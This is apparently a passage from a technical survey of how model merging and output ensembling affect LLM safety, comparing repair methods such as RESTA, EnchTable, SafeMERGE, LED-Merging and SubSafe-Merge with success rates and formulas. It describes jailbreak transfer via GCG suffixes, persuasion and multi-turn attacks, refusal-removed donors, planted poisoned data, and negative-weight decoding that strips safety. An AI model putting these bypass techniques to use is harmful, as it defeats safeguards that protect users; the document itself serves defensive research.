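A merged model can inherit its base's vulnerability to a kind of attack without being vulnerable to every prompt that works on the base. Tan and colleagues found this pattern in fine-tuned models. GCG succeeded on an average of 43% of requests against the same six base models, and on 45% when they ran a new search against each fine-tuned model. But when they tried the prompts found on the bases against the fine-tuned models, only 18% worked.

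*Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports a similar result for models that take images as well as text. Images that jailbreak the base model often fail on fully fine-tuned versions of it, but an attack that simulates the effects of fine-tuning during its search transfers much better. Replaying the base model's known jailbreaks is therefore a weak test of a new merge.

Whether a jailbreak prompt still works after fine-tuning can be partly predicted from the base model alone. Tan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal states that successful prompts produced in Llama-2-7B. Using states from about the middle of the network onward, the classifier correctly predicted around 75% of the time whether a prompt would also work on a fine-tuned copy that wasn't used in the classifier's training. This suggests that fine-tuning leaves in place many of the internal features that attacks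 exploit.

The effect also appears in large models. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Their attack transferred to these models on 52% to 64% of requests. Full fine-tuning changes more of the model and might reduce transfer at that size, but they did not test this.

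It is less clear where the inherited weakness first arises. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* calls the shared starting point a "pretrained backbone" and suggests that the weakness goes back to pre-training. But all six bases had already received alignment training, so the weakness could equally come from that, for instance because it concentrates on the first few tokens of an answer. The experiments can't separate the two possibilities.

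Knowing which base a merged model comes from usually helps an attacker, but a strong enough attack can succeed without that knowledge. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* reports that suffixes developed for merges of one base worked much less well on merges of another, which the researchers take as evidence that the weakness is specific to the base. Tan and colleagues found the same tendency, but their attack still often succeeded on more than 60% of requests against models from a different base.

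Ma and colleagues have the more direct evidence that merged models inherit weaknesses from their base, because they ran the same attack on a base and on its merges. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* doesn't report how its attack performed on the unmerged bases. Tan and colleagues do report this, and their attack succeeded on 82% to 100% of requests when aimed directly at the six unmerged bases. Ma and colleagues also included donor models whose refusal had been removed, so they could see weaknesses that came from a donor, as in Phi-4-mini. The other two studies used only harmless fine-tuning and could not have found these weaknesses.

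How robust merged Llama 3 models appear depends on the attack. Ma and colleagues describe merges of Llama-3.1-8B as robust because GCG succeeded only 6% to 12% of the time and templates 22% to 24%. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* reports similarly low GCG success rates of 17% to 22% against merges of the slightly older Llama-3-8B, but its new attack succeeded 68% of the time. Ma and colleagues did not test that attack, so the low rates for Llama-3.1 may not hold against it.

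## Can a merging method protect or restore safety?

When a model has lost some of its refusals, several merging methods can make it about as safe as the original aligned model, at least on plain harmful requests. Some of these methods barely reduce the model's skill, while others remove most of the skill the developer wanted to add. Few have been tested against jailbreaks, so it is much less clear whether the repaired models would resist a determined user.

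### Adding safety back by arithmetic

If fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals, an obvious repair is to add a task vector for safety. RESTA, which Bhardwaj, Do and Poria proposed in 2024, gets this vector by first making an aligned model worse. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the aligned model on harmful questions and answers until it complies. The difference between the aligned model and the harmful copy is the safety vector, which the developer adds to the model that needs repair:

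θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + α (θ_aligned − θ_harmful)

RESTA performed very unevenly when researchers later compared it with their own methods. In *EnchTable*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied it to three public specialist models built on Llama-3-8B. The share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer fell from 80% to 2% for a coding model and from 47% to 4% for a mathematics model, but rose from 8% to 23% for a medical model.

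*SafeMERGE* reports a loss of skill with RESTA instead. On a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on medical questions, RESTA lowered the rate of harmful answers from 12.5% to 5.8%. But it also lowered accuracy on medical questions from 72.6% to 57.1%, close to the model's 55.2% before fine-tuning. The test used substitutes for RESTA's original harmful data, which was unavailable, so the original vector might have done better.

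Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, need no harmful data. They fine-tune an aligned model for a task and then average the result with the model they started from:

θ_merged = (1 − λ) θ_aligned + λ θ_fine-tuned

Averaging the weights of an aligned model and its fine-tuned version is the same as adding the task vector at strength λ instead of full strength. It works only if refusals recover faster than the new skill fades as λ falls. Farn and colleagues tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, each fine-tuned for reasoning, medical advice, coding and using software tools. Fine-tuning made the models less safe in every case. Averaging often brought the attack success rate close to the aligned model's while keeping or improving task performance. It also restored much of the general instruction-following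 that Llama-3 had lost.

That is a good result for such a simple method, but Farn and colleagues compared it only with dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to limit overfitting. *SafeMERGE* reports weaker results for a Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on school mathematics. Merging it with the aligned model cut harmful answers only from 22.1% to 17.7% and lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 65.7%. However, the formula printed in *SafeMERGE* adds the aligned weights instead of averaging them, so the paper may have tested a slightly different method.

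Neither approach suits a specialist that somebody trained from the pretrained model, because such a specialist never had alignment to restore. MergeAlign, from Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, adds the changes from both kinds of training to the pretrained model:

θ_merged = θ_pretrained + (θ_specialist − θ_pretrained) + (θ_aligned − θ_pretrained)

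The method adds everything the specialist learned to the aligned model without subtracting any part of the alignment vector. Thakkar and colleagues used it to merge Llama-3-8B-Instruct with specialists in medicine and finance. The merged models were as safe as the aligned model on two sets of fixed harmful prompts and lost little of their specialist performance.

Merging the whole models by SLERP gave similar specialist performance but about 10% lower safety scores. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that interference between the models' weights caused the difference. A simpler explanation is that blending an aligned model with an unaligned one keeps only part of the alignment vector.

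With Qwen2.5 models, MergeAlign made a coding specialist safer with little loss of performance, but it made a mathematics specialist less safe and worse at mathematics. Thakkar and colleagues suspect that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights. A developer therefore can't assume that adding a complete alignment vector will make a model safer.

### Controlling how much safety to add

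Wu and colleagues designed EnchTable to make the safety vector more reliable. Like RESTA, it starts with an aligned model and trains a harmful copy, here on 1,000 unsafe questions and answers. But during this training it replaces the network with a linear approximation:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_aligned) + (θ − θ_aligned) · ∇f(x; θ_aligned)

∇f measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. In a truly linear model, the effects of two task vectors would add up, so a safety vector learned this way should interfere less with other skills.

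EnchTable then adjusts the length of the safety vector Δ to suit the specialist's task vector τ:

α = β ‖τ‖ / ‖Δ‖

By default, the method scales the safety vector to a tenth of the task vector's length (β = 0.1). In each layer, it shrinks the safety vector further if the two vectors' main directions overlap.

The most successful version changed only the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, which process each token separately. Unsafe answers fell from 80.2% to 1.9% for the coding specialist, from 47.1% to 0.6% for the mathematics specialist and from 8.3% to 0.2% for the medical specialist. The coding score dropped by three points, and the mathematics and medical scores hardly changed. A version that changed the attention parts instead cut unsafe answers from 32% to 5% on a Qwen2.5 coding model and from 65% to 15% on a Mistral model, and both models' coding scores rose slightly.

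Both additions to RESTA mattered. With the attention version, 3% of the coding specialist's answers were unsafe. This rose to 81% without the length adjustment, no better than before the repair, and to 64% without the linear approximation. The strength of the safety vector, β, also needs tuning, because raising it above about 0.12 made the coding specialist less safe again.

The three Llama specialists ended up giving a smaller share of unsafe answers than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose share was 3.0%. They may have been safer, or they may have refused too much. Wu and colleagues measured usefulness with coding tasks, mathematics problems and medical exam questions, which would not show whether a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous.

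### Replacing only the layers that drifted

RESTA changes a whole model even if only some of its layers have lost safety. *SafeMERGE* tries to find those layers and leaves the others unchanged. It works on models fine-tuned with LoRA, so the change to each layer, ΔW, is already separate from the original weights. The developer also needs a safe copy, made by giving the same aligned model some extra safety training.

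For each layer, the method compares the aligned model's weights with those of the pretrained version:

V = W_aligned − W_pretrained

C = V Vᵀ / ‖V‖

ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW)

Multiplying ΔW by C keeps only the part that lies along the directions in which alignment training changed the layer, with more weight on the strongest directions. If ρ is close to 1, fine-tuning moved the layer mostly along those directions. If ρ is close to 0, it moved the layer mostly in other ways, and the method treats this as a sign of lost safety. When ρ is below a threshold, usually about 0.7, the method blends the layer with the same layer of the safe copy:

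ΔW_merged = α ΔW_task + (1 − α) ΔW_safe

The best settings gave the task version 70% to 80% of the weight. The method blended 28 or 29 of the 64 adapted layers in the Llama models and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models.

The next table gives the share of harmful answers from models fine-tuned on school mathematics. For the mixed-data column, the researchers added 2,500 safety examples to the mathematics training and did not merge any models.

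| Model | Aligned model | After fine-tuning | Mixed data | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% | 28.3% | 12.5% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2% | 25.3% | 13.7% | 8.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2% | 22.1% | 12.5% | 10.1% |

With SafeMERGE, mathematics accuracy rose in three of the four models and fell by at most half a point in the fourth. Results for medical questions were similar. Scores for general knowledge and instruction-following stayed about the same.

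Three of the repaired models were safer than the aligned models they came from, probably because the safe copy had extra safety training. SafeMERGE therefore adds some new alignment as well as restoring the old. Mixing the same safety examples into the fine-tuning data gave much of the same safety improvement, and may be easier for a developer who controls the training. Merging is more useful for a model that is already fine-tuned.

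Selecting layers by the cosine test worked much better than selecting them by how far fine-tuning had moved them. With the distance test, Llama-3.1's mathematics accuracy was 42.1%, compared with 78.5% with the cosine test, and the model gave more harmful answers.

But the cosine test can't distinguish an update that extends alignment training from one that undoes it, because reversing the sign of every change in ΔW leaves ρ the same. This may matter little after harmless fine-tuning, the only kind the study covered, but it could matter much more for a model that somebody trained to stop refusing.

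### Keeping safety and skill in separate weights

A layer may contain both weights that matter for refusal and weights that matter for mathematics, so some methods work on a finer scale than whole layers. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give an early example in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*. They mask the task vectors to isolate the part related to safety, then reuse the original aligned model's parameters for that part when they merge.

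Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, a different group from the Ma and colleagues behind SkillSafe-Bench, blame two features of standard merging for the loss of safety. Standard methods select weights by the size of their changes, which is a poor guide to what the weights do. They also let changes for safety and changes for skill collide in the same weights. LED-Merging starts from the pretrained model and treats safety as one of the tasks:

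1. Locate. For each task, score every weight on examples of that task, in much the same way as Wei and colleagues scored the weights behind refusal. Do this in both the pretrained model and the fine-tuned one.
2. Elect. Keep the weights that score highly in both models.
3. Disjoin. Discard any weight that more than one task has elected, then add the remaining changes to the pretrained model.

A discarded weight keeps its pretrained value, so it carries neither the safety change nor the skill change. The rule is strict, and its cost is clear from the merges with mathematics specialists:

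| Model | Harmful requests answered | School mathematics correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, aligned | 21.5% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics specialist | 42.0% | 79.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, LED-Merging | 21.0% | 49.9% |
| Mistral-7B, aligned | 54.8% | 50.2% |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics specialist | 46.0% | 75.4% |
| Mistral-7B, LED-Merging | 16.0% | 50.3% |

On Llama-3, a developer would have done better not to merge, because the aligned model was about as safe as the merge and solved far more of the math problems. On harder competition problems, the merge scored 16.1%, compared with 24.6% for the aligned model and 36.7% for the specialist. *LED-Merging* says in its abstract that the method preserves 95% of performance and gives 52.39% on school mathematics as an example, but that score is only two thirds of the specialist's.

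The Mistral merge was much safer than either parent but barely improved at school mathematics. Skipping the third step raised its mathematics score to 72.9% and its attack success rate to 63.0%. The method evidently protects safety largely by discarding changes needed for the new skill.

Merging preserved coding ability better. The merge of the aligned Llama-3 with a coding specialist answered 14.8% of harmful requests. It solved 37.8% of one set of coding problems, while the specialist solved 42.7% and the aligned model solved 3.7%. With a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, a merge for safety, mathematics and coding answered only 4% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, compared with 28% for the aligned model. A merge that is much safer than the aligned model may also refuse harmless requests, but the main results don't include a test for this.

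### Using safety data to set the coefficients

Hammoud and colleagues showed that merging can spread misalignment from one model to another. To prevent this, they proposed changing how the developer chooses the task vectors' coefficients, while leaving the vectors themselves unchanged. The developer generates synthetic examples of safe answers and of each skill, then searches for coefficients that make the merged model do well on all of them. Ma and colleagues point out that this requires data and a new search for every merge.

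The search can reduce the influence of an unsafe donor. But when one coefficient applies to a donor's whole task vector, the search can't remove the damage to refusal and keep the donor's skill. Hammoud and colleagues measured safety with fixed prompts. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* found that the method barely weakened a transferred jailbreak, though none of the merges in that test had an unsafe donor.

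### Removing the part of a donor that weakens refusal

SubSafe-Merge, from Ma and colleagues, tries to separate a donor model's skill from its damage to safety without using any data. It needs the aligned base model and a public copy of that model with refusal removed. In each layer, the few directions in which these two models differ most make up the safety subspace. Ma and colleagues also used these directions to screen donors. The main tests used eight directions per layer, but a single direction per layer worked equally well on Qwen.

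Before merging, the method removes the part of each task vector that lies in this subspace:

θ_merged = θ_base + Σ λᵢ (τᵢ − Pτᵢ)

Here P keeps only the part of a vector along the safety directions. Suppose a donor's change to a layer has a length of 0.5, made up of 0.3 along the safety directions and 0.4 at right angles to them. The safety part's share of the squared length is 0.3²/0.5², or 0.36, and removing that part leaves only the 0.4. This hardly alters the changes from mathematics and coding donors, whose shares are about 0.001, but removes nearly all of the change from the refusal-removed donor, whose share is 0.99.

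Ma and colleagues merged a refusal-removed donor into each of three bases at λ = 0.6. Each cell gives the attack success rate on 400 plain requests, then the rate under GCG on 50 requests:

| Base model | Unmerged | Ordinary merge | SubSafe-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% → 48% | 46% → 54% | 18% → 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% → 22% | 31% → 34% | 18% → 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% → 50% | 59% → 68% | 48% → 66% |

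On plain requests, all three merges returned to about their base models' level. School mathematics scores stayed within two points of the ordinary merge's. Simply reducing the donor's share to λ = 0.2, the idea behind Farn and colleagues' method, still left Qwen answering 26% of plain requests.

This is good evidence that the projection can find and remove one kind of damage, but weaker evidence that a developer can keep a useful skill from a damaged donor. With a share of 0.993, the projection leaves about 8% of the length of Qwen's task vector, so the repaired merge is close to the base model. The developer could get nearly the same result by not merging the donor. A more useful test would use a donor that had lost its refusals in the same way but had also learned a new skill.

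The GCG results should also be interpreted cautiously. If the repaired merges are close to their bases, they should perform about as well as them under attack, but the Qwen merge did 12 points better than its base, the Llama merge 6 points better and the Mistral merge 16 points worse. Chance probably explains much of this, because the test used only 50 requests and a new search for each model. Ma and colleagues warn against reading too much into GCG rates at or below the base's.

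They attribute the Mistral merge's 66% to the weakness of its base. That explains why the rate didn't fall far below 50%, but not why it was as high as 66%. In a request-by-request comparison, the merge's difference from the base fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

### Where the projection fails

SubSafe-Merge can remove only damage that lies in its safety subspace, and there are other ways to weaken refusal. Ma and colleagues merged several donors into Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 20% of plain harmful requests before merging:

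| Donor | Share in the safety subspace | Ordinary merge | SubSafe-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal removed by the same recipe | 0.99 | 46% | 18% |
| Refusal removed by a different recipe | 0.32 | 62% | 42% |
| Fine-tuned on general instructions | 0.034 | 28% | 29% |
| Fine-tuned to stop refusing | 0.001 | 47% | 45% |

The last donor is the most worrying because it answered 63% of plain harmful requests by itself, yet its share was as low as a mathematics donor's. The projection removed almost none of the damage on plain requests and lowered the rate under GCG only from 62% to 60%. Where the overlap was partial, the projection repaired some of the damage on plain requests but none under GCG, where the rate was 50% for the ordinary merge and 54% after the projection.

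Ma and colleagues also measured the shares of six public versions of Qwen2.5-7B whose refusals had supposedly been removed. Five of them answered between 42% and 68% of harmful requests. Of those five, only one had a share near 1, two had shares of about 0.3, and two had shares of 0.002 or less. Even two releases by the same author had shares that differed by a factor of about 100.

A developer therefore can't rely on the overlap test without knowing how a donor's refusals were removed, which public model pages may not explain. A high overlap share is still a good reason to reject or repair the donor.

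The projection also removes changes along these directions whether they weaken or strengthen refusal. If a donor had learned to refuse more reliably through such changes, SubSafe-Merge would remove that improvement. The method makes most sense when a developer wants only the donor's skills.

SafeMERGE treats changes outside its safety directions as potentially harmful, while SubSafe-Merge treats changes inside its own that way. The rules seem opposite because the two methods find their safety directions differently. SafeMERGE uses the full difference between the aligned and pretrained models, which includes chat style and instruction-following as well as refusal. SubSafe-Merge uses only the changes made to remove refusal.

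Ma and colleagues compared the two approaches on the damaged Qwen merge. The version of SafeMERGE they used finds suspect layers with SubSafe-Merge's subspace and deletes the changes to those layers. The results were almost the same on plain requests and mathematics. The layer method had a lower rate under GCG, 24% against 36%, but that difference could easily be due to chance, and it disappeared with jailbreak templates.

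### Which repairs have faced jailbreaks?

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from plain requests, as the last column of this table shows:

| Method | Models tested | Safety test | Cost in skill | Jailbreaks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESTA, as later teams ran it | Llama, Qwen and Mistral, 7–8B | Plain requests | Large on several tasks | None |
| Averaging with the aligned model (Farn and colleagues) | Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, 1.5–9B | AdvBench and HEx-PHI | Small at the best λ | None |
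| MergeAlign | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, 7–8B | BeaverTails and red-team prompts | Small, except in mathematics | None |
| SafeMERGE | Llama and Qwen, 7–8B | DirectHarm and HEx-PHI | Under half a point | None |
| LED-Merging | Llama and Mistral, 7–13B | HarmBench and SORRY-Bench | Most of the gain in mathematics | None |
| EnchTable | Llama, Qwen and Mistral, 7–8B | Four lists of plain requests | Up to four points | Nine fixed, one iterative |
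| SubSafe-Merge | Llama, Qwen and Mistral, 7–8B | HarmBench | None found | GCG on all three; templates and Crescendo on Qwen |

Farn and colleagues and the SafeMERGE researchers both say they left out jailbreaks because they were studying accidental loss of safety. That limit is reasonable for a study, but a developer who releases a repaired model will have to deal with both problems.

None of the main results for these methods includes a direct test of over-refusal either. This is a serious gap, because a model could also score better by refusing more requests of every kind. For example, the ordinary merges that Choudhary and colleagues tested still refused jailbreak prompts but could no longer judge how harmful a request was.

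EnchTable has the widest set of jailbreak results. Wu and colleagues tried three changes of writing style, five persuasion techniques, a prompt containing an example of a harmful answer, and DRA, an attack that disguises the request and revises it for up to 20 rounds. With role play, slang and misspellings, the unrepaired specialists often gave unsafe answers more than 40% of the time, and the aligned Llama model did so 30% to 60% of the time. The repaired specialists did so less than 10% of the time. Persuasion was more effective against the repaired models. When prompts misrepresented their purpose, the repaired coding and mathematics models still gave unsafe answers 25% to 45% of the time, down from more than 80% before the repair.

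The repaired models had unsafe rates near zero under DRA, the only one of these attacks that adapts to the model's answers. But the aligned model already resisted DRA well, so this was not a demanding test, and Wu and colleagues did not try GCG or PAIR. Their scoring was also generous to the models, because it would count a harmful answer as a failed attack if it contained any phrase from a list meant to detect refusals. The list includes everyday expressions such as "However" and "do not".

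The jailbreak results for SubSafe-Merge are more discouraging, since the repaired Qwen merge remained as vulnerable to jailbreak templates as its base. Crescendo, the multi-turn attack, succeeded on 14% of requests before the projection and 16% after it, compared with 20% for the base. Those rates are low partly because Ma and colleagues used a small 3-billion-parameter model as the attacker.

Ma and colleagues conclude that a merged model cannot be more robust than its base. This limit makes sense for SubSafe-Merge, which only removes changes that a donor would have made. It may not apply to methods that add safety, since EnchTable's repaired models resisted several fixed jailbreaks better than the aligned Llama model did. To test whether that advantage is real, researchers would need to run an adaptive attack such as GCG on the repaired and aligned models and measure how many harmless requests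 each refuses.

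## How are the outputs of several models combined, and what does that do for safety?

An output-level ensemble can combine its members' probabilities for each token, choose among their complete answers, or pass those answers to another model that writes the final answer. The rule for combining outputs largely determines how much one model's refusal affects the final output. In several experiments, mixing in a safer model's probabilities greatly reduced harmful output with little loss of skill. Few of those experiments included an attack aimed at the combined system, and some methods work partly by making the system refuse more requests of every kind.

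### Two ways to average probabilities

The arithmetic mean adds up the members' probabilities for a token, after multiplying each by the member's weight wᵢ:

P(y | x) = Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(y | x)

The normalised geometric mean multiplies the probabilities instead:

P(y | x) = (1/Z) Π Pᵢ(y | x)^wᵢ

In both formulas the weights add up to 1. Z is the total of the products over all tokens, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum:

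log P(y | x) = Σ wᵢ log Pᵢ(y | x) − log Z

Before a language model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score for each token, called a logit. Adding the members' weighted logits gives the same result as the geometric mean, so the terms "logit ensembles" and "logit fusion" in papers usually refer to this rule.

### One refusal under four rules

Suppose three models receive the same harmful request and would refuse it with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. For simplicity, suppose also that the first token determines whether an answer is a refusal.

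| Rule | Calculation | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 3 | 0.63 |
| Geometric mean | 0.433 / (0.433 + 0.208) | 0.68 |
| Majority of three independent draws | 0.081 (all refuse) + 0.747 (exactly two refuse) | 0.83 |
| Any refusal counts | 1 − (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) | 0.99 |

In the second row, 0.433 is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, and 0.208 is the cube root of the matching product for compliance, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9.

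With the first three rules, the ensemble refuses less often than either of its two safer members would alone. If the software always picks the most probable token instead of sampling, the ensemble refuses every time under either mean, because refusal has a probability above one half.

The arithmetic and geometric means differ more when one model is nearly certain. If the third model's chance of refusing drops from 0.1 to 0.001, the arithmetic mean falls only to 0.60, but the geometric mean falls to 0.30. Under the geometric mean, a single very confident model can therefore outweigh two others, which helps if it refuses and does harm if it complies.

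Counting any refusal looks best in the table, but the same rule applies to harmless requests. If member i refuses a share rᵢ of them, the ensemble's share r satisfies:

max rᵢ ≤ r ≤ Σ rᵢ

Suppose each of the three models refuses 10% of harmless requests. The ensemble refuses 10% if the models all refuse the same requests, 27% if their refusals are independent, and 30% if their refusals never overlap. A majority vote would refuse about 3% in the independent case.

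Combining models also protects less against harmful requests when the same jailbreak weakens all of them. If a jailbreak lowered each of the three models' chance of refusing to 0.1, the ensemble would refuse only 27% of the time, even if one refusal were enough.

### Choosing among complete answers

Voting on complete answers is easy when the answers are numbers or multiple-choice options. Two models rarely write the same paragraph, so ensembles for open-ended questions need another way to choose. *When to Ensemble* (Yun, Ki and colleagues, 2025) reviews several. Some systems train a classifier or a ranker to pick the best answer, and others try cheap models first and call an expensive one only if the answer seems unreliable.

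A ranker that rewards detailed, helpful answers might rank one harmful answer above two short refusals. To improve safety, a developer can instead label each answer as harmful or harmless and return one from the larger group. Some rules also let the ensemble return nothing when its members agree too little, as consensus sampling does to guard against unsafe members.

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), the defence that Chao and colleagues tested against replayed GCG prompts, applies a majority vote in this way to one model's answers to several altered copies of a prompt. It randomly changes some characters in each copy, checks which answers are harmful and returns one that agrees with the majority. The idea is that strings found by gradient search stop working when a few characters change.

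If each altered copy defeats the attack with probability a, the chance that the vote over N copies comes out safe is:

P(safe) = Σ C(N, t) aᵗ (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 to N

Here N is even, ties count as safe, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and a = 0.8, the vote is safe 99% of the time. With a = 0.4, it is safe only 37% of the time, slightly below the 40% for a single copy. Voting makes the more likely result even more likely, both here and in an ensemble of different models.

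With enough altered copies of the prompt, GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 98% to below 1%. PAIR's prompts are in ordinary language, which survives small spelling changes much better, and its success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 fell by only about half.

Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive version of GCG, which did no better than the original. Because gradients can't be computed through SmoothLLM's vote, they optimised the attack prompts against an approximation of SmoothLLM and then tried them on the real defence. This is weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack optimised directly against SmoothLLM would be. The defence also lowers accuracy. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of the characters changed, Llama-2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

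SmoothLLM uses a single model, so all the answers come from the same weights and alignment training. It can protect against adversarial prompts that stop working when slightly altered, but it has no other model to compensate when the model's refusals are weak.

### Passing answers to another model

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, introduced a system in which models read and rewrite each other's answers. In the first layer, several models called proposers each answer the prompt. Each model in the next layer receives the prompt and all those answers, then writes an improved one. After one or more rounds, a single model, the aggregator, writes the final answer.

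The default version used six open-weight models and three layers, so it generated 13 complete answers per prompt. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 to compare a system's answers with those of a reference model. The default version had a win rate of 65.1% on this benchmark, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o and 43.9% for the aggregator alone, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat. The same aggregator also did much better when it wrote a new answer than when it picked one of the proposals. With two layers, six different proposers had a 61.3% win rate, against 56.7% for six answers from one model, so some of the gain came from the variety of models.

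These results are about quality and don't show whether a mixture of agents refuses harmful requests. The aggregator writes the final answer, so its alignment matters most. But if any proposer complies with a harmful request, the aggregator's prompt will contain a harmful answer along with instructions to build on it. Those instructions warn that some of the answers may be biased or incorrect, but they don't mention harm. Using other models' text is also a risk if an agent is deceptive, which *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (2025) investigates.

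### Blending with a small clean model

Averaging probabilities has more direct evidence on safety, starting with an experiment on flawed training data. A developer may be unable to check everything that a large model learned from, but may have enough checked data to train a small one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Purifying Large Language Models by Ensembling a Small Language Model*, mix the logits z of two such models:

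z = α z_large + (1 − α) z_small

With α = 1, the output comes from the large model alone. Lowering α gives the small model more influence, and the developer can change α at any time without retraining.

To test the method, Li and colleagues created the flaw by fine-tuning Llama-2-13B on 300 questions and phrases paired with insulting answers. They used the ordinary Llama-2-7B as the clean model. The table gives results with little randomness in the sampling. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and LogiQA tests logical reasoning.

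| Weight of the large model (α) | Overlap with planted insults | LAMBADA | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 62.9 | 76.3% | 40.3% |
| 0.8 | 59.1 | 77.0% | 38.9% |
| 0.6 | 43.5 | 77.1% | 36.3% |
| 0.4 | 9.9 | 76.8% | 35.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 76.2% | 30.7% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 74.9% | 27.0% |

The trade-off, which Li and colleagues call minor, was small on LAMBADA, where the small model was already nearly as good as the large one. It was larger on LogiQA, where the blend at α = 0.4 had lost more than a third of the large model's advantage and still produced some of the planted text.

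As α decreases, the overlap falls slowly at first and then suddenly, which the formula helps to explain. Suppose a planted token leads the best alternative by a in the large model's logits and trails it by b in the small model's. Its lead in the blend is αa − (1 − α)b, which is positive only while α is above b/(a + b). If a = b, that threshold is one half. A developer who lowers α a little and sees hardly any improvement may therefore see a large one after lowering it slightly more.

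A similar test planted 300 unusual pieces of code in CodeLlama-13B to stand in for copyrighted work. At α = 0.6, the blend produced 87% fewer exact copies of eight tokens in a row. The share of programming problems it solved within ten tries fell only from 49.3% to 48.5%.

The method depends on the small model not having the same flaw. Li and colleagues could guarantee that because they planted the flaw in only one model. Their experiments cover copied text, poisoned data and leaks of private information, but not jailbreaks. A small model would help against a jailbreak only if it refused where the large one complied, and clean training data doesn't ensure that it would refuse.

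### Mixing models trained for different aims

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, use the geometric mean to combine models that each had training for a different aim, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Their method, MOD (multi-objective decoding), has a theoretical justification that plain averaging lacks. Alignment training often rewards good answers while penalising a model for moving away from a reference model. In theory, the best model for a reward Rᵢ is then:

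Pᵢ(y | x) ∝ P_ref(y | x) exp(Rᵢ(y | x) / β)

Here y is a whole answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. Multiplying such models together, with weights that add up to 1, gives:

Π Pᵢ(y | x)^wᵢ ∝ P_ref(y | x) exp(Σ wᵢ Rᵢ(y | x) / β)

The combined model is the best one for the weighted sum of the rewards, so the user can choose how much each aim matters without new training. Shi and colleagues also prove that merging weights does not guarantee this, because the best model for a mix of aims may not be any weighted average of the specialists' weights.

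In practice, the models are only approximately optimal, and MOD applies the rule one token at a time, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge may give worse answers. Even so, using MOD to combine three versions of Llama-2-7B equally, trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, gave 12.8% more reward than merging their weights. Retraining a model for both harmlessness and humour balanced the two better than MOD did, but took more compute.

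MOD can also combine models of different sizes if they share a vocabulary. Shi and colleagues mixed a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and one for general quality. The weights in the table follow that order, and lower ToxiGen scores mean less toxic output:

| System | ToxiGen | Coding | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 5.0 | 41.7 | 33.0 |
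| Safety model | 0.0 | 26.2 | 45.5 |
| General model | 1.1 | 27.4 | 49.5 |
| Mix, 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.34 | 0.01 | 22.0 | 48.5 |
| Mix, 0.57 / 0.10 / 0.33 | 0.63 | 35.4 | 49.0 |
| Mix, 0.75 / 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.58 | 45.1 | 44.0 |

The last mix removed most of the coding model's toxicity and slightly improved its coding. The equal mix was the least toxic but wrote worse code than any of the three models alone, so the weights matter a good deal. The main experiments measure toxicity and reward, which don't show how the mixture would respond to a jailbreak.

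The same arithmetic can remove safety. Shi and colleagues gave a safety-trained model a negative weight, which subtracts its influence. As its weight moved from 0 to −4 and the other model's from 1 to 5, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and the mixture answered dangerous questions enthusiastically. Merging the models' parameters with the same numbers produced only repeated words. Anyone who runs the models can set a negative weight, but an ordinary user can't. In *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) put Li and colleagues' method and MOD in a group called "safe decoding", which also includes work on jailbreaking a 70-billion-parameter model using a 13-billion-parameter one.

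Later methods choose the weights automatically. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) resets them for each block of text to favour whichever aim is doing worst. "Robust" here means robust to conflicts between aims, not to hostile prompts. The method did better than equal weights in a test with up to ten values, rights and duties, but both approaches did worse as the number of aims grew.

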